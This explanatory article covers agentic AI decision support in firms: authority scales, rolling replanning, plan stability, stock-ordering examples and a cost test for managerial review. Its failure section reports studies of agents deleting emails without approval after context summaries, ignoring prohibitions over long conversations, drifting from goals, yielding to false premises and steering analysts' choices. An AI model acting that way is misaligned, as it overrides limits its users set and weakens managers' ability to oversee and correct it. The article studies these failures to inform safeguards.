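# Agentic AI for decision support in organisations: how systems revise recommendations and where managers stay in control

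## What agentic decision support is

A decision-support system is software that gives a person information, forecasts or recommendations for a decision. Examples include a monthly sales report and a program that estimates for a bank's loan officer how likely an applicant is to repay. With these tools, a person asks a question, the software answers, and the person decides what to do. In agentic decision support, an AI agent keeps monitoring the organisation's conditions and revises its recommendations without waiting for a request. In some firms, it also carries out the revised plan.

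### From reports to agents

Research on decision support grew out of studies of organisational decision-making at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in the late 1950s and early 1960s, and became a field of its own in the mid-1970s. Many early business tools pulled figures out of company records. Others applied hand-written rules, such as "when stock falls below 200 units, order 500 more". *Emergence of Agentic AI* (Haque, Ridoy and colleagues, 2026) dates the research era of hand-written rules to the 1950s through the 1970s and gives their main weakness as learning nothing and failing when the input changed even slightly. Companies kept building such systems long afterwards. In 1992, well before AI agents, engineers installed a program called Mistral at the Ridracoli dam in Italy, where it reads the monitoring instruments and diagnoses the state of the dam around the clock.

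Forecasting software replaced some of the rule-writing with patterns from past data, so a retailer could estimate next week's demand in each shop from several years of sales. Optimisation software used these forecasts to search for the plan that best met a goal, such as minimising total cost, within limits like lorry capacity or staff hours. Planners still had to rerun both on a schedule, and specialists had to update the models by hand when the environment changed, as Haque and colleagues note of statistical learning generally.

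Large language models, which read and produce text, made it possible for decision support systems to also use information from suppliers' emails, contracts and meeting notes. On its own, a language model only returns text. In the 2020s developers began connecting these models to "tools", functions that a model can call to fetch data or change something in another program. With tools, a model can look up stock levels, run an older forecasting program, compare the result with the current plan and send an order. Agents often still rely on older software. For example, an agent that monitors a warehouse may get its numbers from a conventional forecasting model and its plan from a conventional optimiser.

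An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools and responding to what it observes. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found no widely accepted definition, and they note that leading developers stress different things. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them by whether the language model directs its own process and tool use. A system that only calls tools, one that pursues a long objective alone and one that changes with experience may all be called agents. This variation has practical effects, and Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 user study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from the agent.

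### Adaptation, initiative and authority

Much of the confusion about agentic decision support comes from failing to distinguish how much a system adapts, how much initiative it takes, and how much authority it has to act.

Adaptation can mean changing a plan or changing the system that produces it. A route planner that recalculates when a road closes changes its plan, but its program stays the same. Retraining a forecasting model every night on the day's sales changes the model itself. Agentic decision support has to be able to revise its plans, but the underlying system doesn't have to change. Initiative concerns who starts the work. Some systems run only on request, while others run continuously and determine when something deserves attention. Authority is what the system may do without a person's agreement.

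The first two can vary independently, as a typology in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) shows. It rates AI systems on eight dimensions, including "self-improvement", which runs from static systems to speculative ones that rewrite themselves, and "operation", which runs from on-demand to self-organising. In ratings from February 2025, Microsoft's Copilot agents scored high on operation because they ran continuously until switched off, but low on self-improvement because they adapted only when a user changed their settings. OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches and summarises sources, reasoned more elaborately than the Copilot agents but worked only in separate sessions. Some of these ratings are informed guesses, because the vendors disclose little, and the products have since changed, but the contrast between the dimensions still holds.

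The typology has no dimension for authority. The closest one, "interactivity", rates which tools a system can use, not what it is permitted to do with them. For example, an agent connected to the purchasing system may be allowed to draft orders but not send them.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. They argue that developers choose it deliberately, whatever the agent's capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every step, while an agent that can only use a calculator has high autonomy if it runs unsupervised all day. This definition usefully separates autonomy from capability, but it still combines initiative and authority. An agent with initiative but little authority may start running at 3 a.m. and write a memo that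 it cannot act on. An agent with authority but no initiative may sit idle until a manager calls it, then spend money without checking back. Both operate without the user at some point, but they pose quite different risks to the firm.

In older software, too, whether a system learns is independent of what it has authority to do. A hand-written reorder rule never learns but can buy stock if the firm lets it place orders, while a forecast retrained every night adapts constantly but only displays numbers on a screen. A company worried about its agents' spending therefore gains little by freezing their learning.

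### A scale of authority

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of automation back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea vehicles. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined it by separating four stages at which a machine can take over work (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out). They observed that the degree of automation can differ from stage to stage. On the ten-level scale, the computer suggests one option at level 4, executes it if the person approves at level 5, gives the person a limited time to veto it at level 6, and executes it first and informs the person afterwards at level 7.

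The five steps below follow those middle levels. They leave out levels 8 to 10, at which the computer informs people only if they ask, only if it decides to, or not at all. All the examples use the same imaginary wholesaler with a late shipment, so that only the level of authority varies.

| Step | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Reports a condition or a forecast | Shows the buyer that a container will arrive eight days late and that stock will run out in five |
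| Recommends | Proposes an action, which a person carries out | Suggests buying 400 units from a second supplier; the buyer places the order |
| Acts after approval | Prepares the action and executes it once a person agrees | Fills in the purchase order and sends it when the buyer clicks "approve" |
| Acts unless stopped | Announces the action and executes it after a waiting period | Tells the buyer that the order will go out at 4 p.m., and sends it then unless the buyer cancels |
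| Acts and reports | Executes the action, then tells a person | Places the order and lists it in the buyer's daily summary |

The forecast, supplier and quantity can be the same in every row. The largest change is between the third step, "acts after approval", and the fourth, "acts unless stopped", because the effect of doing nothing reverses. If the buyer is away and doesn't respond, the system places no order at the third step but orders 400 units at the fourth.

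Two common phrases mark the same boundary. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can intervene. A system that "acts unless stopped" has a human on the loop. A system that "acts and reports" has one only if the report arrives while the buyer can still intervene, such as before the lorry leaves.

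Feng and colleagues based their recent scale for AI agents on the user's role, which moves from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. They illustrate all five levels with one agent handling the same request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI. Their levels do not match the five steps above because each level covers a whole task, while the older scale describes a single action. At the "approver" level, the user only signs off on consequential actions or supplies a missing password. In the table's terms, the agent acts after approval for a few actions and on its own for the rest. The observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

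It therefore makes more sense to attach authority to kinds of decision than to whole systems. The wholesaler might let its agent place orders below €5,000, require approval for larger ones, and let it only advise on whether to drop a supplier. A spending limit is easy to enforce, but a rule that requires approval for "consequential" actions is harder, and Feng and colleagues list as an open problem how an agent can reliably tell which actions need approval. If a firm lets the agent decide this, that decision becomes part of the agent's authority.

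They also propose measuring an agent's level by running it on a task alone, adding human help step by step, and recording the least help with which it passes a set threshold. This measure fits poorly with their own argument, because the least help an agent needs depends largely on its capability, and a firm may have good reasons to grant an agent less authority than it could competently use.

All of these scales record who has the right to decide, but a person can hold that right and still have little effect on what happens. Economists describe this as a gap between formal and real authority.

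### Over-reliance and under-reliance

The simplest way to judge a person's response to a system's recommendation is to ask whether the recommendation was right and whether the person accepted it.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **System right** | Appropriate acceptance | Under-reliance |
| **System wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate override |

Under-reliance is rejecting a system's output when it is right. Over-reliance is accepting its output when it is wrong, or without the scrutiny the decision calls for. Over-reliance often results from automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary information. In one aviation experiment, every pilot who received a false automated instruction to shut down an engine did so, although they said in interviews that they would only have reduced its power to idle. This result shows that the bias can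 be strong, but not how common it is in offices, where managers usually have more time than pilots.

Automation bias also occurs when a system gives no alert, as people who rely on a monitor tend to miss the problems it misses. This matters particularly for an agent that monitors conditions continuously, because the absence of an alert amounts to advice to keep the current plan. Counts of accepted and rejected recommendations don't include these cases.

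Over-reliance and under-reliance need to be measured together. Suppose an agent is right in 90 of 100 recommendations. A buyer who accepts them all makes 10 mistakes of over-reliance. A more suspicious colleague rejects 20 recommendations, of which 8 were wrong and 12 right. If rejecting a wrong recommendation always leads to a right decision, and rejecting a right one always leads to a wrong decision, the colleague makes 14 mistakes, 2 of over-reliance and 12 of under-reliance. Whether the colleague did worse depends on what the mistakes cost. If a bad order costs ten times as much as a missed good one, the buyer's mistakes cost as much as 100 missed good orders, and the colleague's as much as 32.

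The exercise requires a known correct answer, and many managerial decisions have none. An invoice total is right or wrong, but there are several defensible answers to whether to close a branch, how to price a new product or which of two sound suppliers to favour. Informed managers with the same figures will differ on these questions because they weigh risk, customers and staff differently. If the agent recommends a 5% price cut and the sales director keeps the price where it is, the case doesn't fit any row in the table. Calling the director's choice under-reliance assumes that the agent's objective is the correct one for the firm, which the director may dispute.

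The outcome may not show whether a recommendation was good. A large umbrella order can be sensible given the forecast and still lose money in a dry month, and nobody sees the result of a plan the manager rejected. Luck tends to average out over hundreds of similar stock orders, but a firm that closes one branch has only one outcome to judge by. Managers also seldom accept or reject a recommendation outright. For example, a buyer who cuts a proposed order from 400 units to 300 has only partly accepted it.

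In these cases, an observer can still judge whether the manager looked at the evidence, considered an alternative and asked what the system had no data on. Under the second half of the definition of over-reliance, which is meant for such cases, a manager who approves a sound plan without reading it has over-relied, even though the case would count as a success in the table. Experiments that count errors need tasks with known answers, so their error rates apply more readily to a manager's checkable decisions than to questions of strategy.

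### What firms use such systems for at the end of 2026

Large companies account for most of the growth. In the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion report scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Scaling is more common in office and technical work than in manufacturing. *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, IDM's trade-press account of the same survey, reports that 12% of all respondents are scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. These figures cover agents of every kind, including those that write code, so the share of firms with agents that monitor and revise business plans is presumably smaller.

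IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,667 senior executives responsible for AI between April and June 2026. Of these, 48% said that agents act across workflows, but 75% said that governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action (EconoTimes, *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions*, 2026). IBM sells such systems and the respondents run AI programmes, so the 48% figure may well overstate how common this is in ordinary firms.

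Supply chains are the most natural setting for continuous replanning, and PYMNTS's *AI Agents Take the Controls in Supply Chains* (2026) describes agents that shorten decisions there from days to minutes, though this doesn't show that the decisions are better. Firms in neighbouring trades remain cautious about letting agents act. In PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), every wholesale firm surveyed, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms limited their agents to look-up access, which lets an agent retrieve information but not execute anything. At such a wholesaler, the agent can warn of a late container and perhaps suggest a second supplier, but the buyer still has to place the order.

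## How an agent monitors conditions and revises a plan

A revision is a change to a plan or recommendation that a system has already given. The wholesaler's agent makes one when it learns that a container will arrive eight days late and proposes buying 400 units from another supplier. Most of the method comes from production planning, where factories were recalculating their schedules as orders and forecasts changed long before AI agents existed. Language models have changed some of the steps and introduced new ways for a revision to go wrong.

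### One cycle

Suppose the agent manages the stock of a single product. Each cycle has seven steps:

1. Collect data. The agent reads last week's sales, the stock in the warehouse, the orders on their way and any messages from the supplier.
2. Compare the data with what the plan assumed. The plan assumed sales of 100 units and delivery within a week, but the shops bought 140.
3. Update the forecast. The agent estimates how much of the extra demand will last.
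4. Compute a new plan. An optimiser or an ordering formula turns the forecast into order quantities for the coming weeks.
5. Compare the new plan with the old one. The agent works out what would change, what the change would save and whom it would disturb.
6. Recommend or act. Depending on its authority, the agent advises the buyer, asks for approval or places the order.
7. Record the result. The agent stores the forecast, the order, the buyer's decision and later the actual sales, so that the next cycle can measure the forecast error.

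The second step only works if someone has recorded the plan's assumptions. An order for 100 units doesn't show whether the planner expected delivery in one week or three, so an agent can't tell from the order alone whether a later delay conflicts with the plan.

Firms commonly use separate programs for the third and fourth steps, forecasting and planning. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ORPR*, a study of stock ordering at the Chinese online retailer JD.com, point out that the planning program treats the forecast as given, so a small forecasting error can grow into a large ordering error. A single model trained to go straight from data to orders avoids the handover between programs, but they note that such models often treat short-term noise as a pattern.

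The fifth and sixth steps can leave a choice to staff, as they do at the online fashion retailer Zalando. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (Birr, Huelden and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that sets discounts for Zalando's sales events. A forecasting model predicts how many units of each article will sell at each discount. An optimiser then picks the discount that maximises long-term profit plus α times the revenue from the event, where α is a weight that staff choose. A higher α means deeper discounts and more revenue now but less profit later. The tool computes plans for several values of α and shows their predicted results side by side. Staff then pick a plan, because the forecasts alone cannot determine how much later profit to give up for revenue now.

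### When to replan

Plans usually cover more time than a firm is ready to commit to. *An Analytic Framework for Evaluating Rolling Schedules* defines rolling-horizon planning as computing a plan for several periods, carrying out only the first period's decisions, then updating the data and repeating the process. A wholesaler with an eight-week horizon places this week's order on Monday. The following Monday, it drops the finished week, adds a new one at the end and recomputes the plan. Planning the later weeks can change this week's order. If a promotion starts in week 5 and the supplier needs four weeks to deliver, this week's order has to include the stock for it, which a one-week plan would miss. In the paper's simplified cost model, costs always fall as the horizon gets longer.

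*Bus Fleet Electrification Planning Through Logic-Based Benders Decomposition and Restriction Heuristics* (2025) simulates a bus fleet's switch to electric vehicles under uncertain prices and compares a plan made in year 1 and never revised with one recomputed every year. Annual replanning saved about 3.5%. When prices spiked temporarily, the recomputed plan postponed the investments due in year 5 to years 6 and 7, after the spike had passed, and achieved 99% of the saving possible with perfect knowledge of future prices. With an announced price decline, it achieved 77%. These averages come from only four simulated price paths per scenario, and they may not carry over to decisions that are harder to postpone than bus purchases, such as ordering next week's stock.

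A trigger is the condition that makes a system reconsider its plan. A periodic trigger is a scheduled time, such as every Monday. An event trigger is an occurrence such as a machine breakdown, a late container or a forecast error above a set limit. Periodic triggers let staff and suppliers know when changes may come, but with a Monday schedule, the system doesn't respond to a problem that appears on Tuesday until six days later. Event triggers let the system respond at once, but if the limit is too low, it will reconsider the plan even for minor errors.

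How often an agent should revise its plan depends on how fast conditions change. Zalando reviews discounts weekly in ordinary periods. Birr and colleagues report that sales events take up around 35% of the company's year and last 6.2 days on average. A weekly forecast would hardly change before an event was over, so Zalando updates its demand forecasts daily for these events.

Replanning more often isn't always better. In *Bayesian dynamic scheduling of multipurpose batch processes under incomplete look-ahead information*, Zheng, Li and Li (2025) studied chemical plants that make several products on shared equipment. Schedulers there see only part of what is coming. For example, a supplier may warn of a delay just 24 hours ahead. The researchers' method estimates how likely each planned operation is to be disturbed. When it receives new information, such as a two-hour delay in one task, it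 updates those probabilities and replans only if the likely impact is unacceptable. On four benchmark problems, they compared this method with a system that drew up a completely new schedule at fixed intervals. Their method gave lower long-term costs and fewer disruptive changes, and in some scenarios it cost less than fixed-interval replanning at any frequency they tried. Shortening the fixed interval did not reliably reduce costs. This result is a good reason not to let a continuously running agent recompute its plan every minute, even though it could.

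Many firms also freeze the first part of the plan, so the system can't change it or needs special permission to do so. In *Metrics development for the visualisation and prediction of material delivery schedule variations*, Jonsson, Kjellberg and Bystedt (2025) examined the delivery schedules that suppliers in the European car industry receive from their customers. Customers often update these schedules weekly, daily or several times a day. The frozen period normally matches the time an order takes to pass through the workshop. Work on orders in that period has already begun, so changing them tends to raise costs and delay other deliveries.

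Freezing part of a plan reduces the firm's ability to respond, though sometimes very little. In the simulations of *Freezing the Master Production Schedule Under Rolling Planning Horizons*, freezing up to half of the planning horizon had only a marginal effect on production and stock costs. According to *Enhancing Rolling Horizon Production Planning Through Stochastic Optimization* (2024), however, the design of the frozen period becomes critical when capacity is tight and demand is uncertain, so freezing half the plan may raise costs more for a firm that often runs short of capacity.

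Planning software can apply such limits automatically. *Time Fence Control*, part of Oracle's planning documentation, describes "firm" orders, whose quantity and date the program may not change. The program also releases planned orders by itself if they meet set criteria and fall within a window that starts on the current date. The organisation has therefore authorised the program to act on near-term orders, while later ones remain proposals. A buyer who wants to stop an order must do so before it enters the window.

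### A stock-ordering example

A numerical example can show how strongly a plan should respond to new data. The wholesaler expects to sell 100 units a week, with a standard deviation of 20. The buyer orders once a week, and delivery takes one week. Next week's order will arrive two weeks from now, so current stock and today's order together have to last until then.

Expected sales over two weeks are 200. The standard deviation over two weeks is 20 × √2, or about 28, because high and low weeks partly cancel out. To have a 95% chance of not running out, the wholesaler adds 1.645 standard deviations as safety stock. It therefore orders up to

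200 + 1.645 × 20 × √2 ≈ 247 units,

counting both the stock in the warehouse and the orders on their way. In an ordinary week it sells 100, has 147 left and orders 100.

Then one week it sells 140, which leaves 107. Even with the forecast unchanged, the wholesaler orders 140 units to get back to 247. Whether it orders more depends on how far it raises the forecast. A common method, exponential smoothing, moves the forecast part of the way towards the latest sales:

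new forecast = old forecast + weight × (actual sales − old forecast).

The weight sets the speed of the response. The table keeps the safety stock at 47 and compares two weights.

| | Weight 0.3 | Weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| New weekly forecast | 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 112 | 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 104 |
| New order-up-to level | 2 × 112 + 47 = 271 | 2 × 104 + 47 = 255 |
| This week's order | 271 − 107 = 164 | 255 − 107 = 148 |

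Each unit added to the forecast adds two units to the order, because the stock has to last two weeks. This is a small example of the growing error that Zhao and colleagues describe.

Suppose demand has in fact shifted to 140 a week, perhaps because a competitor has closed. The correct level is now 327 units, and both responses fall short. With 271 units, the wholesaler has about a 37% chance of getting through the next two weeks without running out, and with 255, about 18%. If sales stay at 140, the faster forecast passes 130 after four weeks and the slower one after 14, so with the lower weight the wholesaler would lose sales for much of a season.

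Now suppose the week's sales were noise and demand is still 100. The faster method has ordered 24 units too many and the slower one 8. If the following week sells 100, the faster method cuts its next order to 93 and the slower one to 99. Under the faster method, a supplier expecting steady orders of 100 receives orders for 164 and then 93.

The buyer cannot tell from one week's sales which case applies. If sales follow a normal distribution, a week of 140 or more happens by chance about 2.3% of the time, or slightly more than once a year. A wholesaler with 1,000 such products would see about 23 of them reach that level by chance each week, and an agent that treated each one as a shift in demand would keep making mistaken revisions. Two such weeks in a row are much stronger evidence, since they happen by chance in only about one in 2,000 pairs of weeks, but waiting for the second week raises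 the risk of empty shelves. Information from outside the sales figures can settle the matter sooner. If the buyer knows that one customer bought 40 units for a wedding, the forecast should stay at 100.

### Whether a revision is worth making

A new plan can be better than the old one and still not be worth the trouble of switching. The rule is to revise only if the cost of keeping the old plan, less the cost of the new one, exceeds the cost of changing:

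cost of old plan − cost of new plan > cost of changing.

The agent has to estimate the costs of both the old and new plans from the latest information. It can't reuse its original estimate for the old plan, because that estimate used the old forecast.

In *New lot-sizing formulations for less nervous production schedules*, Kazan, Nagi and Rump (2000) assign a cost to each production run that a change of plan adds or cancels, and to each unit it adds to or takes from a run that goes ahead. They also assume that a change to a nearer period costs at least as much as the same change to a later one. On this view, a frozen period is the extreme case, in which the firm treats near-term changes as too expensive to make.

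Suppose keeping the old plan would cost €1,200 in shortages and storage, and the new plan €700. The new plan requires an extra run (€250), a cancelled run (€200) and 100 more units in a third run (€1 each). Switching would save €500 but cost €550, so the old plan is better than the new one. But a plan that only enlarges the third run might cost €950 in shortages and storage, saving €250 for €100 in changes. An agent that computes the ideal new plan and only then compares the saving with the cost of switching will reject the new plan and never find this option. Kazan and colleagues include the costs of change in the calculation that produces the new plan, so their method can find it.

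The rule is hard to apply for two reasons. First, some costs of changing a plan are hard to price, such as a supplier's loss of trust or the confusion of staff who receive a third schedule in a week. Inderfurth (2024), in *Analytical Planning Stability Research*, notes that almost all research on the subject therefore measures stability separately from cost. Second, keeping the old plan today doesn't mean keeping it for good. If next week's sales will show whether demand has shifted, the agent should count only the cost of waiting a week. It will revise too readily if it counts the cost of following the old plan for the whole planning horizon.

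Plan instability, which production planners call "nervousness", means frequent changes to a plan that do more harm than good. *A Comparison of Strategies to Dampen Nervousness in MRP Systems* notes that in production with several levels, a change in one order can force changes at other levels, so revising an order for bicycles can also mean revising the orders for wheels and spokes. Agents add to the risk because they can compute a new plan with very little effort, while the people who have to carry it out still deal with the disruption.

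Sridharan, Berry and Udayabhanu (1988), in *Measuring Master Production Schedule Stability Under Rolling Planning Horizons*, examined how to measure stability when plans roll forward. A simple measure adds up the sizes of the changes in planned quantities, whether increases or decreases, over the periods both plans cover, and divides the total by the quantity first planned. In the stock example, the old plan was to order 100 units in each of the next four weeks. With a weight of 0.3, the new plan is 164 units this week and 112 in each of the following three. The changes of 64, 12, 12 and 12 total 100, which divided by 400 gives an instability of 25%. With a weight of 0.1, the plan becomes 148, 104, 104 and 104, and the instability is 15%.

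Some of this instability is unavoidable. If the wholesaler had left its forecast at 100, it would still have ordered 140 units this week to replace what it sold, giving an instability of 10%. Inderfurth reports that with this kind of ordering rule and a constant forecast, the order placed differs from the order planned by, on average, the mean absolute forecast error, which is about 16 units a week in the example. He also finds that the level of stock held to protect against shortages has no effect on stability. A wholesaler that wants 99% protection instead of 95% needs more stock, but once it holds that stock, its orders will fluctuate no more than before.

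A single percentage does not distinguish between very different kinds of change. *An improved metric for measuring multi-item multi-level schedule instability under rolling schedules* separates changes in quantity from changes in timing. Some of the measures compared in *On the comparison of plans* (2010) count only jobs that move to an earlier start, which suits a factory where later starts cause no problems. For staff rotas, *A Variational Quantum Algorithm for Multi-Skill Project Scheduling* (2026) proposes a penalty for every assignment that differs from the previous calendar, because workers expect predictable plans, but its experiments do not use the penalty. All such measures need to be read alongside costs, because a plan that is never revised has zero instability, whatever it costs.

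### What a language model adds

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) names three steps that an agent built on a language model repeats: plan, act and observe. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back to it. The harness can also include approval checkpoints, such as a rule that an order must wait for the buyer's click. Because the rule is in the harness, it applies whatever the model writes.

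Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, built a stock-ordering agent that follows the cycle closely. In each period, the surrounding software sends the model one message containing the current stock, orders on their way, past sales, the quantity recommended by a conventional ordering formula and the model's own notes from earlier periods. The standing instructions list the formula's assumptions, including stable demand and on-time delivery. The model returns an order, a step-by-step rationale, a short summary for people and any changes to its notes. It starts afresh each period, so the notes are its only memory of its earlier reasoning. A typical note records that delivery takes three periods instead of the one period promised.

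The benefit is clearest when something happens that the formula doesn't account for. In one test with sales data from the clothing retailer H&M, the formula recommended ordering nothing because it counted 936 units as on their way. The model identified several shipments as long overdue, inferred that they were lost, reduced the figure to 390 and ordered 210. A programmer could have written a rule for lost shipments, but would have had to anticipate them. The model can also use product descriptions and dates, for example to predict that swimwear sales will follow the season. It could also take account of a supplier's email about a strike. In Baek and colleagues' simulations, combining a model with the formula earned more than either alone.

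The written rationale can help a manager who has to approve the change if it includes the assumption that failed, the changes to the plan and the evidence that would reverse the decision. "Demand is rising, so I increased the order" meets at most the first of these requirements. A fluent explanation can also accompany a wrong revision, as another of Baek and colleagues' cases shows.

### How these revisions fail

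In that case, demand varied randomly around 100 with a standard deviation of 25, and sales in the ninth period happened to reach 145. The model treated this as a shift to a higher level of demand and forecast 145 to 150 for the next period, a larger adjustment than either weight in the stock example would have produced. Sales over the next five periods were 115, 89, 102, 73 and 63. By then the model had recorded the supposed shift in its notes, and it kept adjusting the note when it should have deleted it, so the guess became an unstated assumption of every later plan. A buyer who saw only the new order and its summary would have had no reason to suspect that the higher forecast rested on one good period. If the agent's notes recorded the evidence for each assumption and a date for checking it again, both the buyer and the agent could catch such mistakes.

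Most tests of the other failures involve personal assistants, programming tasks or games, so they are better evidence that these failures occur than of how often they would occur in a firm's planning.

An agent can also keep using facts that are no longer true. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested the hard case, where new information implies that an old fact is obsolete but doesn't state it. For example, a user mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, a broken leg. An assistant that then recommends a cycling route has failed to connect the two facts. Across 400 such scenarios, the best model tested answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. Models often retrieved the new information and then gave advice that ignored it. The test dates from May 2026, and newer models may well do better. Stock levels are also easier to keep current, because the agent can read the latest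 figure from a database in every cycle. A closer business parallel is a supplier writing that it is moving production overseas. The delivery time in the agent's notes is then probably wrong, even if the message doesn't mention delivery.

Collecting information and revising a plan in response are separate abilities. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do when they come across a ready-made solution to their task. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents found the solution in 79–81% of runs but used it in only 37–50% of cases. On the AppWorld benchmark, they saw in over 90% of attempts that a command would return the complete solution, but used it in fewer than 7%. Agents may sometimes have held back because a ready-made answer can look like cheating. That doesn't explain the results of *AdaExploreBench* (2026),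 where agents had to notice when the hidden rules of a simplified environment changed. Current agents had trouble revising their view of the rules there too. A log showing that the agent opened the supplier's message is therefore not proof that the plan reflects it.

Forgotten constraints threaten a manager's control more directly. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so long-running agents periodically replace their history with a summary. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest which emails to delete, but to delete nothing until told to. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before the summary. Afterwards, when the user told it only to continue, it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had kept the task but dropped the instruction to wait, so the agent appeared to be carrying on normally.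 Across a wider set of tests, summaries preserved only 17% of such constraints on average.

Agents can also become less likely to obey prohibitions even when they still have the full history. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), a large Mistral model obeyed one prohibition 73% of the time at the fifth turn of a conversation and 20% at the 25th. Its compliance with a second prohibition fell from 100% to 53%, but stayed at 87% or higher for three others. Over the same turns, the model followed three instructions to do something at least 93% of the time. Google's Gemma 4 31B obeyed every rule through turn 20, so the problem depends heavily on the model. This matters to managers because many of their limits are prohibitions, such as not to use a certain supplier or not to send an order before approval.

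Repeating the instruction after the summary helped, but Wang and colleagues still counted unauthorised deletions in 13 of 100 sessions. Storing constraints separately and adding them back after each summary preserved more than 90% of them. A firm can also build its most important limits into the harness or the purchasing system. Software that rejects any order above €5,000 doesn't depend on the model's memory, and the company can then focus its rules on which limits to set.

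Over a long task, an agent may also drift from its goal. A buyer's agent told to minimise total cost might gradually start minimising stock, which is one part of that cost, and let shortages grow. *Technical Report* (2025), an evaluation of goal drift in language-model agents, gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing ones over long tasks. All the agents it tested drifted to some degree. Newer models resist drift better. In a simulated hedge fund described in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent agents kept to their goal of maximising profit even under pressure to abandon it, but when they took over the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued in the wrong direction. A company that upgrades its model but gives the new one the old agent's records may therefore carry the problem over. Restating the goal and checking the plan against it at the handover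 would be a sensible precaution, though the experiment doesn't show that it would be enough.

Finally, an agent may give in when a user pushes back. If the buyer says that the 140-unit week was a one-off, the agent should lower its forecast only if the buyer has a reason, such as the wedding order, and not because the buyer dislikes the larger order. Chao and colleagues tested a related weakness with requests that assumed an outdated fact, such as one for a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". Models often accepted the premise despite evidence against it in the conversation, which shows that the wording of a request can outweigh evidence the agent already has. These users asked only once and didn't argue, so the test provides little evidence about how a model would respond to an insistent manager.

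A firm may not see that a buyer disagreed with the agent if the agent changes its recommendation to match the buyer's. Suppose the agent recommends 164 units, the buyer wants 100, and the agent changes its recommendation to 100. The record then shows that the buyer followed the agent's advice. If the agent keeps its recommendation of 164 and logs the buyer's 100 as an override, with the reason, the firm can later check which figure was right.

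## Theory: when a manager's review is worth having

### Formal and real authority

A buyer who approves every order an AI agent proposes has the right to decide, but may have little effect on what the firm buys. In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, writing about human organisations, distinguished formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over it. According to *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), real authority depends on who has the information and the practical ability to shape the decision. A director may sign off an investment that an analyst in effect chose by gathering the figures and writing the proposal.

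In November 2026 the management scholar Nicolai Foss applied this distinction to AI agents in an essay called "The Illusion of 'a Human in the Loop'?", which Heil describes in *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion* (2026). Foss puts the agent in the analyst's place, though he grants that agents aren't subordinates with incentives in the usual sense. He builds on a trial described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). Researchers told the analysts' agents to favour a randomly selected option, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time.

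An agent can also gain real authority by selecting what the manager sees. If the wholesaler's agent compares six suppliers and shows the buyer three, it has rejected the other three. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) makes this point about any system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs. It draws on an older economic argument that competition between advocates limits selective reporting. A firm could apply that argument by having a second agent argue for a rejected supplier, though the benefit would be smaller if both agents ran on the same model. Foss similarly worries that if three departments consult the same AI and recommend the same investment, they may simply share its premises.

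When a manager loses real authority, the firm is worse off only if the manager's review would have made the decisions better.

### A test for review

Suppose a manager checks each recommendation before it takes effect. On average, review pays if

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × M

where

- p is the chance that the recommendation is wrong
- d is the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong recommendation
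- L is the loss avoided by correcting it
- c is the cost of the review
- f is the chance that the reviewer overrides a right recommendation
- M is the cost of doing so.

The left side is the expected saving from corrected mistakes. The right side adds the reviewer's time to the expected harm from rejecting good advice.

Suppose that 5% of the agent's recommendations on the wholesaler's larger orders are wrong, and that each costs €10,000 if nobody corrects it. A review takes half an hour and costs €40. The buyer also overrides 5% of the right recommendations, which costs €2,000 each time. The table compares a buyer who corrects half of the wrong recommendations with one who corrects 15%.

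| Per 1,000 orders | d = 0.5 | d = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss avoided | €250,000 | €75,000 |
| Cost of overriding right recommendations | €95,000 | €95,000 |
| Cost of review | €40,000 | €40,000 |
| Net result | €115,000 gain | €60,000 loss |

Review gains €115 per order in the first case and loses €60 per order in the second. It breaks even at a detection rate of 27%. Few firms know their own detection rate, though they can measure it with experiments.

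The less observant buyer's reviews would lose money even if her time cost nothing, because she would avoid €75,000 of losses and cause €95,000. With these figures, review can save money only if the reviewer is at least 3.8 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. A firm that urges its managers to challenge the agent more often will therefore lose money if they become more suspicious of every recommendation.

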